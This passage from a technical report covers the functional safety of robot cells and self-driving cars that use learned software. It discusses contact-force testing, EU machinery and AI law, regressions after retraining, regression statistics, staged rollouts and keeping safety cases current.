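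Technicians test this by running the arm, at the worst speed and position they can find, into a force gauge on a spring about as stiff as the body part, under a soft pad. They add a film that records pressure, because a small contact area concentrates the force. If the flat side of a casting pushes with 100 newtons over two square centimetres, the pressure is 50 newtons per square centimetre, below the limit of about 190 for the back of the hand. A corner with an area of a quarter of a square centimetre can produce the same gauge reading at a pressure of 400 newtons per square centimetre, more than twice the limit.

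Learned picking software can invalidate a contact test even if the arm gets no faster or stronger. For example, technicians may have tested the arm holding castings flat, but after the model is retrained, the arm may hold them with a corner pointing outwards. Technicians therefore have to test the most dangerous grip that the gripper allows, or the integrator has to make that grip impossible.

Weight matters as well. The 2016 specification treats the body part as a mass on a spring, which gives a maximum speed for a brief knock:

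v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body part, m_R the effective moving mass of the robot and its load, and m_H the mass of the body part. For the chest, the specification sets F at 280 newtons, k at 25 newtons per millimetre and m_H at 40 kilograms. A robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms may hit the chest at up to about 0.54 metres per second. If it picks up a part 10 kilograms heavier than the integrator assumed, the limit drops to about 0.45 metres per second.

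### A conventional controller around the learned software

Developers usually make a robot with learned software safe by relying on a fixed-logic safety controller, which stops the arm if its speed, position or force exceeds a set limit. They can then retrain the picking software every week without affecting the proof that the arm stays below, say, 0.5 metres per second.

This works well for injuries that depend on how the arm moves, but much less well when the danger comes from what the arm is holding. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, a box of paper tissues. If the picking software mistakes a hot casting for a cool one and the arm delivers it to a packing bench, the controller registers a normal movement and a worker burns a hand. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a stable controller may faithfully carry out an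 unsafe objective.

Dropped loads are a similar problem. The EU's new machinery law requires control systems to be designed so that nothing the machine holds can fall or fly out. A robot that uses a learned model to grip a casting can break this requirement if the grip is poor, even when the arm is well within its speed limit, and an emergency stop may increase the danger. If the arm stops abruptly from 2 metres per second and the casting slips out 1.5 metres above the floor, it lands about 1.1 metres further on. Engineers can reduce the risk with grippers that stay closed when the power fails, or with a fence strong enough to catch the casting. The main reason to prefer these measures is that neither depends on the learned model.

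The problem of handling the wrong object gets harder with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce the arm's movements directly. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al., 2025) tested such models on simulated tasks with modest changes to the scenes. Success fell from 95% to below 30% after changes to things like the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position. Rewording the instruction had little effect, because the models tended to ignore it. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou et al., 2025) found that models scoring above 90% on the standard version of the same test could drop to 0% when the objects, positions, instructions and surroundings changed.

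A worker who knocks a camera with a ladder could therefore make a reliable robot unreliable, even if the software has not changed. On-site validation of such a cell should cover the camera mountings and include a quick check after maintenance.

Training can also directly reduce unsafe behaviour. In *SafeVLA* (2025), Zhang and colleagues penalised a model for unsafe actions and cut its cumulative penalty for safety violations by about 84% compared with the best earlier method, again in simulation. That improvement is large for a robot but small by the standards of safety functions, where moving up one performance level can mean a tenfold reduction. Newer models may do much better on all three tests. There seem to be no comparable public figures on how often such models handle the wrong object or drop a load in working factories.

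### When the learned part is the safety function

A safety controller can stop the arm for a person only if a sensor detects them. If a neural network processes the sensor's images and misses the person, no conventional component after it can correct the error.

Whether a learned detector needs a safety rating depends on what it is allowed to change. If a certified laser scanner stops the arm at 1.19 metres and a learned camera system can only slow it down earlier, the scanner still protects anyone the camera misses, so the camera needs no safety rating. But if the arm may run faster, or ignore the scanner, whenever the camera detects nobody, missing a person directly endangers them. The Fraunhofer IKS prototype that distinguishes people from automated vehicles is of this second kind, because the robot keeps its speed when the system classifies an approaching object as a vehicle.

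Adler and Klaes (2022) found that the EU's Machinery Directive and its harmonised standards covered software in safety-relevant behaviour but not software based on machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, was the first broad attempt to fill this gap. It classifies uses of AI by their relation to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a robot cell |
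|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety-related system | A camera network that stops the arm for people |
| B | Helps engineers develop that system | A tool that generates code for the safety controller |
| C | Is outside it but can affect it indirectly | Picking software that often drives the arm to its limits |
| D | Is outside it and cannot affect it | A separate camera that inspects finished parts |

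The report divides levels A and B further, according to whether the AI can make decisions automatically. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI that needs additional methods to show that it has the required properties, and Class III covers AI for which no adequate methods are known. A person detector based on a deep network usually belongs in Class II at best. Because the document is a technical report, it gives guidance but contains no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, along with further guidance and worked examples.

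None of this gives an assessor a limit on how many people a system may miss. If the limit for level d applied to missed people, a cell that someone enters every hour would need about 3 million entries without a miss by the 3/n rule, far more than a laboratory can stage. DGUV Forum (2025), the magazine of Germany's statutory accident insurers, concludes that classical methods can't provide a rigorous safety proof for AI in machine guarding. AI software is deterministic at its core, but its behaviour often appears non-deterministic from outside. In guidance published by DGUV, the insurers' testing organisation also sets the principle that continuously learning systems must have no dangerous influence on safety functions.

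A manufacturer can make people easier to detect by controlling what they wear. At a meeting on EU machinery rules in April 2025, the European Trade Union Institute pointed out that some protective devices had required workers to wear "detectable" clothing. But laboratory tests that assume such clothing don't cover a visitor in an ordinary coat.

### Robots that balance actively

Stopping is the standard response to danger in a robot cell because a bolted arm stays where it is when its motors stop and its brakes engage. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so it falls over if a safety controller cuts the power. One that is 1.7 metres tall can hit someone 1.7 metres away, well beyond the 1.19 metres in the earlier example. The Xspark survey notes that stopping can also be hazardous when a robot is carrying a load, and recommends a minimum-risk transition suited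 to the task instead of a stop.

To stop safely, a walking robot might have to put down its load and kneel before switching off. The balance software has to work correctly for the second or two this takes, so it becomes part of the safety function. In many current robots, that software is a neural network trained in simulation. Developers would have to show that it can make the robot kneel safely on an oily floor, with a damaged ankle motor, or just after someone has bumped into it, when the robot is most likely to need to stop.

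Part 2 of ISO 10218 doesn't cover the hazards created by movement when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform, or robots used in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). The committee responsible for ISO 10218 is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance to stay upright, whether they use legs or wheels. Until it is finished, the simplest option for a factory is to keep people far enough away that a falling robot can't hit them, but this removes much of the advantage of a robot built to work where people do.

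### The EU's rules before sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Manufacturers will still assess most machines themselves. For six categories, listed in Part A of Annex I, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated under EU law. Two of the six are safety components sold separately and built-in systems that perform safety functions, when either has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole machine.

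The manufacturer can choose between three procedures. The notified body can examine a representative sample, after which the manufacturer ensures that every unit matches it. It can instead approve the manufacturer's full quality system, or examine each unit, which suits a one-off cell. The law also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to allow correction at any time. They must record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. A later update needs a new assessment if it is a substantial modification.

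The law doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and very few safety components that use machine learning keep learning after sale. Manufacturers therefore need to know whether the phrase covers models that stop learning before sale.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that models trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen are covered, because the risk comes from the nature of learned behaviour and not from when the learning took place. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* uses a working definition that also covers training before use. Both organisations sell these assessments, so the broad reading brings them work. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) thinks instead that a fully trained system that no longer develops is not covered. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine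 learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties, which also fits the narrow reading better.

The wording favours the narrow reading. If every learned component counted, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing to "machine learning". The law also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour during the product's life, a requirement that makes little sense for a frozen model.

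The broad reading fits the law's purpose better. The European Union can put a category in Part A because harmonised standards are lacking or because methods of assessing its risks are uncertain, and both reasons apply to frozen models. The law also forbids machines from changing their own settings or rules, including while they learn, if this could lead to a hazardous situation. A safety function that kept learning would rarely be acceptable under that rule, so on the narrow reading the two categories would apply to almost nothing.

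The dispute matters less for detectors sold separately, because Part B of the same annex lists devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess these devices themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) reports that, at the April 2025 meeting, the official coordinating machinery standards knew of no committee trying to address AI specifically. He thought this might be because few machines seemed to use AI for safety. The Commission also confirmed that manufacturers can't avoid outside assessment where standards are incomplete. Unless a suitable standard appears, a company selling a frozen learned detector would need a notified body under either reading.

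| Product | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Cell with learned picking software and conventional safety functions | Manufacturer |
| Conventional person detector, sold separately | Manufacturer if standards cover it, otherwise a notified body |
| Frozen learned detector, sold separately | Notified body, on either reading, until standards cover it |
| Frozen learned detector, built into a machine by its maker | Notified body on the broad reading, manufacturer on the narrow one |
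| Detector that keeps learning after sale | Notified body |

The answer changes most in the fourth row. On the narrow reading, a robot manufacturer that develops its own detector and builds it into its machines could avoid outside assessment entirely, while a specialist selling the same detector to others could not. There is no obvious safety reason for that difference. Until the question is settled, a manufacturer would be wise to plan for assessment by a notified body, because relying on the narrow reading and being wrong could leave it with machines it can't legally sell.

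An official answer may not come before the law starts to apply. The Commission is preparing a guide to the law and published four draft chapters in October 2026. They did not include the text on AI safety functions because the drafting group had not fully approved it, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission's guide won't be binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

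### Machinery and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, which includes some safety components, and manufacturers feared they would need separate assessments under the AI Act and the machinery law. Under a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer then needs no separate assessment under the AI Act.

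The requirements to be carried over include the quality of training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. Until the machinery law has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show compliance, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change "concerning" because AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards and a failure can kill. The amending law requires a consistent level of protection, and it postponed the high-risk rules for other products to the same date, so machinery is not the only sector affected by the delay. But the protection now depends on how well the Commission rewrites the requirements. For about eighteen months after January 2027, notified bodies may have to assess learned safety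 functions under general rules on control systems, without detailed requirements for the data used to develop them.

### The United States

No American authority has to approve a robot cell before a company sells it or switches it on. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers and has no standard specific to robots. It relies on general rules about guarding machines and isolating them from power during repairs, and on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them. The American national standard for robots, R15.06, adopts ISO 10218, so a careful integrator in the United States does much the same risk assessment and tests as one in Germany. Following the standard is voluntary unless a contract or a local rule requires it, but inspectors can use it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard.

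That approach is weaker for learned safety functions. The danger of a missing fence is well known in the industry, but an employer may have no way of knowing that a retrained camera system overlooks people who are kneeling. OSHA would probably learn of the problem only after an injury or a complaint. The employer, who has the legal duty, usually can't inspect the model or its training data, so it has to ask for test results in the purchase contract, including the longest reaction time and the detection results for each new version.

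## What retraining does to a model, and how a new version is rechecked

A programmer who finds a wrong speed limit in handwritten code can correct one number and check the few places that use it. Engineers can't correct a neural network this way, because most of its numbers, called weights, contribute to many behaviours. Training adjusts the weights together, in small steps, to reduce the average error on the training data. If a car detects people carrying umbrellas too late and engineers add recordings of them to the training data, retraining may also change how the network responds to road signs, lorries and empty pavements. Many of these unintended changes are harmless, and some are improvements.

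### Newly wrong answers

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured this effect in image classification. They compared two networks that had the same design and training images but started training from different random numbers. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4%. Replacing one with the other would leave the accuracy unchanged but make about one image in 20 newly wrong. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 made about 3% of the images newly wrong.

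Yan and colleagues also reduced the problem with a method they call focal distillation. Training penalizes the new network for departing from the old one's output, and the penalty is larger on images that the old one classified correctly. This cut the share of images that the old network got right and the new one got wrong from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate stayed close to 30%. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut that share to 1.7%, but needed about 15 times as many weights, which would be a heavy load for a car's computer. The tests used ordinary photographs and networks that are now old, so the percentages don't apply to driving.

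### Parts that depend on the old model

A better component can make the whole product worse if other parts have adapted to the old one. Suppose an old detector places cyclists 30 centimetres closer to the car than they are. Engineers have tuned the planner to leave a measured gap of 1.2 metres, so the real gap is 1.5 metres. A new detector removes the error, and the car starts passing cyclists at 1.2 metres. Tests of the detector alone would show only an improvement.

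The effect can be much larger when the parts exchange a network's internal numbers instead of a list of objects. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026), Li, Xiao and colleagues replaced the perception part of a simulated driving system with one that differed only in its random starting values. Tested alone, the replacement was almost as accurate as the original (0.586 against 0.593, where 1 is perfect). But it encoded the same information in different numbers, which the unchanged driving part couldn't interpret. The driving score on a right turn into dense traffic fell from 98.6 to 34.9 out of 100.

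Retraining the driving part restored the score to 99.1, and a small layer that translated the new numbers into the old code restored it to 98.5. After a larger change, to different sensors, the translation layer took less than an hour to train, compared with 22 hours for retraining. However, it reached a score of only 91.2, while retraining reached 97.6. The translation layer can save developers useful time, but the experiment covered only one traffic scenario, and the repaired system still needs testing as a whole.

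### Driving models that got worse with new data

The closest public experiment to a real update is *ContinualDrive* (2026), by Li, Mao and colleagues. They trained two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, further on real driving logs, one group of situations at a time. They tried four ways of updating each planner and ran each way three times, with a different random start or order of groups, for 24 runs in total. They then used 56 simulated 20-second scenarios to compare each final version with the one it would replace.

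No version was measurably better than its predecessor. Across the 12 PlanTF runs, there were 146 cases where the new version failed a scenario the old one had passed, and 56 where it passed a scenario the old one had failed. Diffusion Planner originally passed 48 of the 56 scenarios. After one run, which trained only small added layers and left the original weights unchanged, it failed 28 of those 48 and passed two it had previously failed. Training on the last group of logs caused most of the damage. The same group caused similar damage when it came earlier in the sequence, but the next update largely reversed it. A company that released the version between those two updates would have shipped a much worse planner.

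Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier groups into the new training, prevented most of this damage. With it, Diffusion Planner failed one scenario it had passed before and passed two it had failed. Training on all the groups at once also recovered much of the loss, but still didn't beat the original planners' driving scores. Fifty-six scenarios are too few to reveal a small gain, but on a larger set of 630, all eight final versions the researchers retested scored below their predecessors.

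The experiment shows that training on more driving data doesn't guarantee better driving, but it doesn't show that updates usually make commercial cars worse. The researchers trained the original PlanTF themselves, both planners received ready-made lists of objects instead of camera images, and a company would discard a version that scored badly.

Further training can also make a model worse when the data stay the same. *MindDrive* (2025) reports a driving model that improved during two rounds of reinforcement learning. With more rounds, its success rate fell from 55% to 45%, which the paper attributes to forgetting.

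Knowledge of rare objects seems especially easy to lose. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested general image-and-language models that developers had adapted for driving. One adapted model overlooked kerbs and rocks that the original had recognised. Adjusting all the weights caused severe forgetting in unfamiliar settings, while adjusting only some of them preserved more knowledge but gave weaker results on the driving tasks. The study mainly measured what the models could describe in 1,000 rare scenes, so it is only indirect evidence of how a car would drive.

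### Robots that forget earlier tasks

Robot arms can lose whole skills when they are retrained on new tasks. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a simulated robot reached 93% success on new tasks, but its success on the ten earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, with six of them dropping to zero.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, found the same on real robot arms. They taught one model five tasks in sequence and scored each task from 0 to 100, with credit for partial completion. Separate models, each trained on a single task, averaged 86.9. The model trained in sequence without replay averaged 31.4 and scored 20 and 0 on the first two tasks. Replaying old demonstrations during training raised the average to 97.2. Keeping only 2%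 of the old demonstrations was enough to prevent forgetting on average, as long as the training used them often. When they made up only 5% of the training batches, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21 points.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that large models with broad earlier training forget much less than small ones trained from scratch, and that knowledge often survives in a model that seems to have lost it. Zhu and colleagues reply that simulated tasks resemble one another and may overlap with what the models saw in their earlier training. Their own model also had broad earlier training and still forgot badly without replay. Both papers find that including a small amount of old data in retraining helps a great deal.

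In a factory, whoever updates the model may not have that data. A supplier can store its demonstrations and replay them at every update. But an integrator who buys a trained model and adapts it to a new casting may never have had them, and would then have to retest every old part.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that robot training cut a model's score on a visual test from 88.87% to 0.04%. The test consists of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, so guessing would score far higher than 0.04%. The model had probably stopped answering questions in words, but it may still have been able to recognize the objects.

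### Identical training, different robots

A developer can train a model twice with the same method and data and get robots that behave differently. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested 82 trained models on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Four copies of one model, SmolVLA, were trained on the same 200 demonstrations and differed only in their random numbers. Each copy had ten trials, and the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of them. The copies' errors on demonstrations held back from training differed by only about 1%, so the usual offline check did not reveal the difference in behavior.

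That check compares the model's proposed movements with a person's. The person always gets moving in the demonstrations, so none shows an arm that stays at rest. The model type with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, mostly because the arm never left its starting position. Its demonstrations began with a short pause, which it had apparently learned to copy. Removing the pause raised success from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70 for matching models.

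The trials are also noisy. According to *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), the companion study that supplied the robots, even 40 trials per group are too few to detect a difference smaller than about 25 percentage points. A technician who runs ten trials after an update learns little, because an arm that fails to start one time in ten would still start every time in 35% of such checks.

Other experiments found much more stable average scores. Three training runs of the driving planner in *CLOVER* (2026) differed by less than 0.02 points on a standard test, and the success rate of the least stable of four robot models in *HIVE-Bench* (2026) ranged only from 28% to 32%. *WorldToken* (2026) compared 25 pairs of robot models and found that success rates typically differed by less than 2% of their average, but by 25% in the worst pair. Collisions may vary more than overall scores. In *PRISM*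 (2026), collision rates varied so much between runs that the researchers compared models mainly by distance from the recorded path. According to the paper, published results usually come from a single run.

A stable average score is a good sign for the training method, but the model may still fail on different cases each time it is retrained. The two networks in Yan and colleagues' experiment had identical averages but disagreed on a tenth of the images. A developer therefore has to test the exact copy that will go into the product and compare it with the old version case by case.

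### The 90 scenarios that changed

Suppose engineers run the old and new releases of a driving system on the same 10,000 scenarios. The old release fails 100 and the new one fails 70.

| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old release passes | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old release fails | 60 | 40 |

The new release fixes 60 scenarios and breaks 30. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two results on the same cases, ignores the 9,910 scenarios where the releases agree. If neither release were better, each of the 90 changed scenarios would be equally likely to go either way, so there would be about 45 of each. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

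(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more about 0.16% of the time, so the overall improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

But the 30 new failures could all involve the same kind of situation. Suppose 200 of the scenarios show a worker directing traffic by hand, and the old release failed two of them. If the new release fails those two and all 30 new failures are also of this kind, the failure rate in these scenarios rises from 1% to 16%, while the rate everywhere else falls from 1% to about 0.4%. The updated car would be better on average but dangerous at roadworks. Waymo's August 2025 release, which led to a recall over school buses, shows why the kind of situation matters.

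Running the test separately for each kind of situation would reveal the problem in this example, since a split of 30 to 0 gives a value of 30. This works less well for rare situations. Five regressions and no fixes would not be significant at the usual 5% level, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6% of the time. And if engineers test 100 kinds of situation, about five will look significant by chance even if nothing has changed. The test also ignores severity, giving a scraped bumper the same weight as a pedestrian's death. Engineers should use the statistics to judge the overall trend and then look at all 30 regressions individually.

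A total can hide even more than this. In part of the *ContinualDrive* experiment, Li, Mao and colleagues compared PlanTF's results on each group just after training on it with its results at the end. By then, PlanTF had lost 116 passes and gained 117, a net gain of one.

Some of that turnover is random, since two runs of the same update disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. Li, Mao and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the number of regressions with the number that a different random start would produce. This helps engineers decide whether the new data caused the regressions. A regression due to chance is still no more acceptable, because the car will drive with those weights.

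### Deciding what to test again

Engineers do an **impact analysis** before the tests. They list what has changed, what depends on it, and which claims in the safety case relied on the old version. In the robot cell example, where the new detector recognises people faster but reacts more slowly, the list should include the separation distance. The analysis works well for parts with clear boundaries, such as a robot cell's fixed safety controller. For the retrained network, engineers have to assume that any behaviour may have changed. The analysis also misses dependencies that nobody wrote down, such as a planner tuned to a detector's mistakes.

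**The regression suite** is the set of scenarios that every release has to run. It catches old faults that return and any new failure in a situation it covers. Rerunning it takes computing time, so engineers may want to run only some of the tests. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), some of them at General Motors, tried this in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* on simulated cruise control and lane keeping in seven vehicles. The full suite of 224 tests took 59 hours. When the vehicles had behaved alike in a scenario before the update, the method tested only the vehicle that had come closest to failing.

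For one update, this saved up to about three of the nine and a half hours that the relevant tests needed, but it could miss 68% of the failing tests. For another it missed none, and nobody could have known in advance which update would be the safe one. Both updates changed handwritten controllers. When a neural network is retrained, the fact that vehicles behaved alike before may be an even worse guide to how they behave afterwards. Bombarda and colleagues had success with a safer method, changing the order of the tests. Running those that had nearly failed before the update found the first failure after three tests on average, compared with about five in random order, and no failing tests are missed if the rest of the suite still runs.

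A fixed suite also becomes less informative with use, as published approval tests do, because engineers train on data that resemble the scenarios the model failed. Even choosing between versions by their scores has this effect. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good candidates, each of which would fail 70 scenarios on average. If chance decides which ones each candidate fails, the best of the 20 would fail only about 54, and the team would report an improvement that doesn't exist. Here too, a private, regularly renewed set of scenarios would reveal the gap between the reported and actual performance.

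**New tests for the reported fault** have to cover more than the original incident. If a car failed to give way to an ambulance, the tests need to include other ambulances, streets and times of day. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a tool that identifies the cause of a failure found in simulation and generates controlled variations on it. The tool also checks that each variation fails for the same reason, since a car that hits a parked van before reaching the ambulance has a different problem. After an update, engineers can rerun all the variations to see whether the fault is gone, has weakened or now appears under different conditions.

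The new tests should include cases where the old behaviour was right. A car that stops for every flashing light would pass all the ambulance tests but block traffic beside a tow truck. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found this kind of overcorrection when it compared ways of improving a driving model on hard cases. Reinforcement learning on all the weights that plan the route nearly eliminated collisions but made the car drive too cautiously to make normal progress. With the paper's own method, which trains specialists for the hard cases, the model forgot 41% fewer of the cases it had handled before.

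### Trying the new version on the road

In shadow running, the new release receives live sensor data while the old one drives, and engineers compare the two releases' planned actions. This exposes the new release to real light, dirt and unusual road users, and tests whether it responds fast enough on the car's own computer, without adding risk to the public. A robot supplier can do the same by having new picking software propose a grip for each part while the old software moves the arm.

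Shadow running can't show what would have happened if the new release had been in control. If the new release would edge forward at a junction where the old one waits, the log doesn't show whether the other driver would have braked, waved or kept coming. A moment later the real car is still at the line, so the new release is responding to a situation it wouldn't have been in. Similarly, logging a proposed grip doesn't show whether the casting would have slipped. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues scored their PlanTF updates by how closely the planned path matched the recorded one, much as a simple shadow comparison would. This method approved six of the 12 updates. All six drove worse than the original when they controlled the simulated car, though only three did so by a clear margin.

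The comparison also produces more disagreements than people can review. If two releases differed noticeably once every 100 miles, Waymo's fleet would generate about 38,000 disagreements a week. At two minutes each, checking them would take more than 30 full-time staff. A company therefore has to filter them automatically, and the filter may miss the same problems that the driving software misses.

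A staged rollout then gives the new release control of a few vehicles, adding more if nothing goes wrong. Other road users now react to how the release drives, so the rollout can reveal problems that shadow running can't. It also limits how many vehicles receive a bad release. It finds common faults quickly but seldom finds rare ones. Suppose an update introduces a dangerous error that occurs once in a million miles, and each stage lasts a week at Waymo's present mileage.

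| Share of the fleet | Miles in the week | Chance that the error occurs at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38,000 | 4% |
| 10% | 380,000 | 32% |
| 100% | 3.8 million | 98% |

The error would probably pass both early stages and then occur nearly four times in the first week of full service. Longer stages would help, as would starting where the update is most likely to cause trouble. In factories, a supplier with hundreds of customers can update a few cells first, but the parts and lighting in those cells may differ from those in the rest. A factory with only one cell can't roll out the update in stages.

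If a stage goes badly, the operator can roll back by reinstalling the previous release. This is much faster than training a new one, and engineers know the old release's record. Rolling back also restores every fault that the update had fixed. If the update fixed a dangerous defect, the operator also needs to restrict the vehicles or take them off the road. The old release may no longer work properly if maps, sensors or connected software have changed since, so engineers have to test the rollback before they need it. Rollback also depends on somebody noticing the problem, which may not appear in the logs.

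### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Testing will miss some situations, so developers add monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data, a method called out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. The car may meet a Chinese sign, which it wasn't designed to handle, or a rare European sign with too few examples in the training data. The network may also fail to learn a sign despite having enough examples. A monitor may examine the image, the network's uncertainty or the network's output, and an alarm can make the car slow down, stop or ask for help.

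A monitor can wrongly flag familiar inputs or miss unfamiliar ones, and reducing one error usually increases the other. In a 2018 test on small photographs, Liang, Li and Srikant set their monitors to accept 95% of familiar images. A simple monitor that relied on the network's own confidence missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, while their improved version, ODIN, missed 4.3%. The images came from quite different collections, which are easier to tell apart than a familiar road and a slightly unusual one. Comparable figures for the monitors in working taxis and robot cells don't seem to be public.

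Even the better result would be hard to use in a car. At ten images a second, rejecting 5% of familiar images means one false alarm every two seconds. Developers can make the system wait for several alarms in a row, but the car then reacts later.

Monitors also give little protection against regressions. If a retrained network no longer recognizes a worker's hand signals, the worker still looks as familiar as before, so there is nothing unusual for the monitor to flag. Retraining can also disrupt the monitor itself. A monitor that uses a network's confidence or internal activity has to be recalibrated for each version and tested again with it.

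*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes pairing the learned controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify mathematically. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the learned one is about to break a safety limit. Factories already use a basic version, a fixed-logic controller that stops a robot arm. For cars in traffic, the approach is still largely at the research stage, because nobody has a simple, verified controller that can finish an unprotected left turn.

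### Keeping the safety case current

After an update, a safety case is also out of date until someone checks which of its evidence still applies. Suppose it cites a track test of release 12 as evidence that the car obeys hand signals. If release 13 replaces the detector, that test was done with a detector the car no longer uses. Hodge and colleagues argue that developers have to maintain the case throughout the product's life, and that the product should log any event that contradicts it.

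Doing this by hand is slow, and it gets harder as a case grows to thousands of linked claims. Chen and colleagues warn that manual upkeep leads to inconsistencies when a system changes quickly. They built spreadsheet templates that include the period after deployment and can feed a tool that draws the finished argument. Zheng and colleagues want the documents that describe each component's assumptions to have version numbers and change with the model. A computer could then mark every claim that relies on an old version. An engineer who understands both the test and the change would still have to decide whether the old track test is good enough.

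Software can also block a release automatically if a required result is missing or too low. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of such release gates, monitors and audit records across many industries. Many of the studies describe a design or prototype, and fewer test one in realistic production. The review also found that these tools are rarely connected, so an alarm in service seldom leads automatically to the affected claim and the person responsible for it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels and reserves the highest for robots that remain trustworthy "under governed change", but the scale does not certify robots. Car companies may have better private systems, but outsiders can't tell. An authority that wants to know should ask to see the safety cases for the current and previous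 releases together.

### How much to retest

Rerunning every test for every release is the cautious policy, and it is practical for simulated tests because they can run in parallel. The 59 hours of testing in Bombarda and colleagues' experiment consist of 224 tests of about 16 minutes each, so 224 computers could finish them all in little more than 16 minutes. The main cost would then be money, and a developer that can afford to train a large driving model can usually afford to test it. Running only a selection of the simulated tests to save a few hours is hard to justify when that selection may miss two-thirds of the failures.

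Physical tests take people and real time. Each trial with Cowling's robot arm took up to 30 seconds, plus 20 more for someone to put the balls back. At that pace, the 3,000 trials that the 3/n rule requires for a limit of one failure in 1,000 would take about 42 hours, and a small factory can't stop production for a week after every update. It makes sense to use impact analysis to choose the physical tests, concentrate on the changed functions and the worst cases, and use a few other trials to check that the simulations are still accurate.

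The strongest reason to shorten a recheck is that the old release may be hurting people. Suppose a known fault injures one person a week across a fleet, and the full recheck takes two weeks longer than a short one. Waiting for the full recheck then means two more injuries on average. But the short recheck might miss a new fault that injures one person a week and takes eight weeks to find and fix. Releasing early is better if the chance of such a fault is below 25%. If the new fault would injure five people a week, the chance has to be below 5%. Engineers rarely know these probabilities well, and the experiments on retraining give little reason to assume they are small.

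An operator usually has a third option, which is to restrict the product while the full recheck runs. If the fault occurs mainly on freeways, keeping the fleet off them might reduce injuries from one a week to one every ten weeks. Two more weeks of testing would then mean 0.2 injuries on average instead of two, and the fleet could wait for a properly tested release. A factory can slow the arm or put a fence around it. These restrictions reduce rides or production, so companies will be tempted to ship the quick fix instead. There is a good case for doing so only when no restriction would contain the fault and stopping the machines would itself put people in danger.

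## Legal rules for changing software after approval

After a developer retests a new release, the law determines whether anyone outside the company must check it too. Nearly everywhere, the manufacturer first decides whether the change is big enough to require an outside check. Authorities can audit that decision later, but before release they mostly see the changes that manufacturers choose to show them.

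A developer might retrain the pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi. The new version receives the same camera images as the old one and passes the same kind of list of detected pedestrians to the planner. In the developer's tests, it misses 40 of 10,000 pedestrians, compared with 50 for the old version. Although the change looks like a routine improvement, no authority has examined the network the car now uses to detect people.

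### UN Regulation No. 156, step by step

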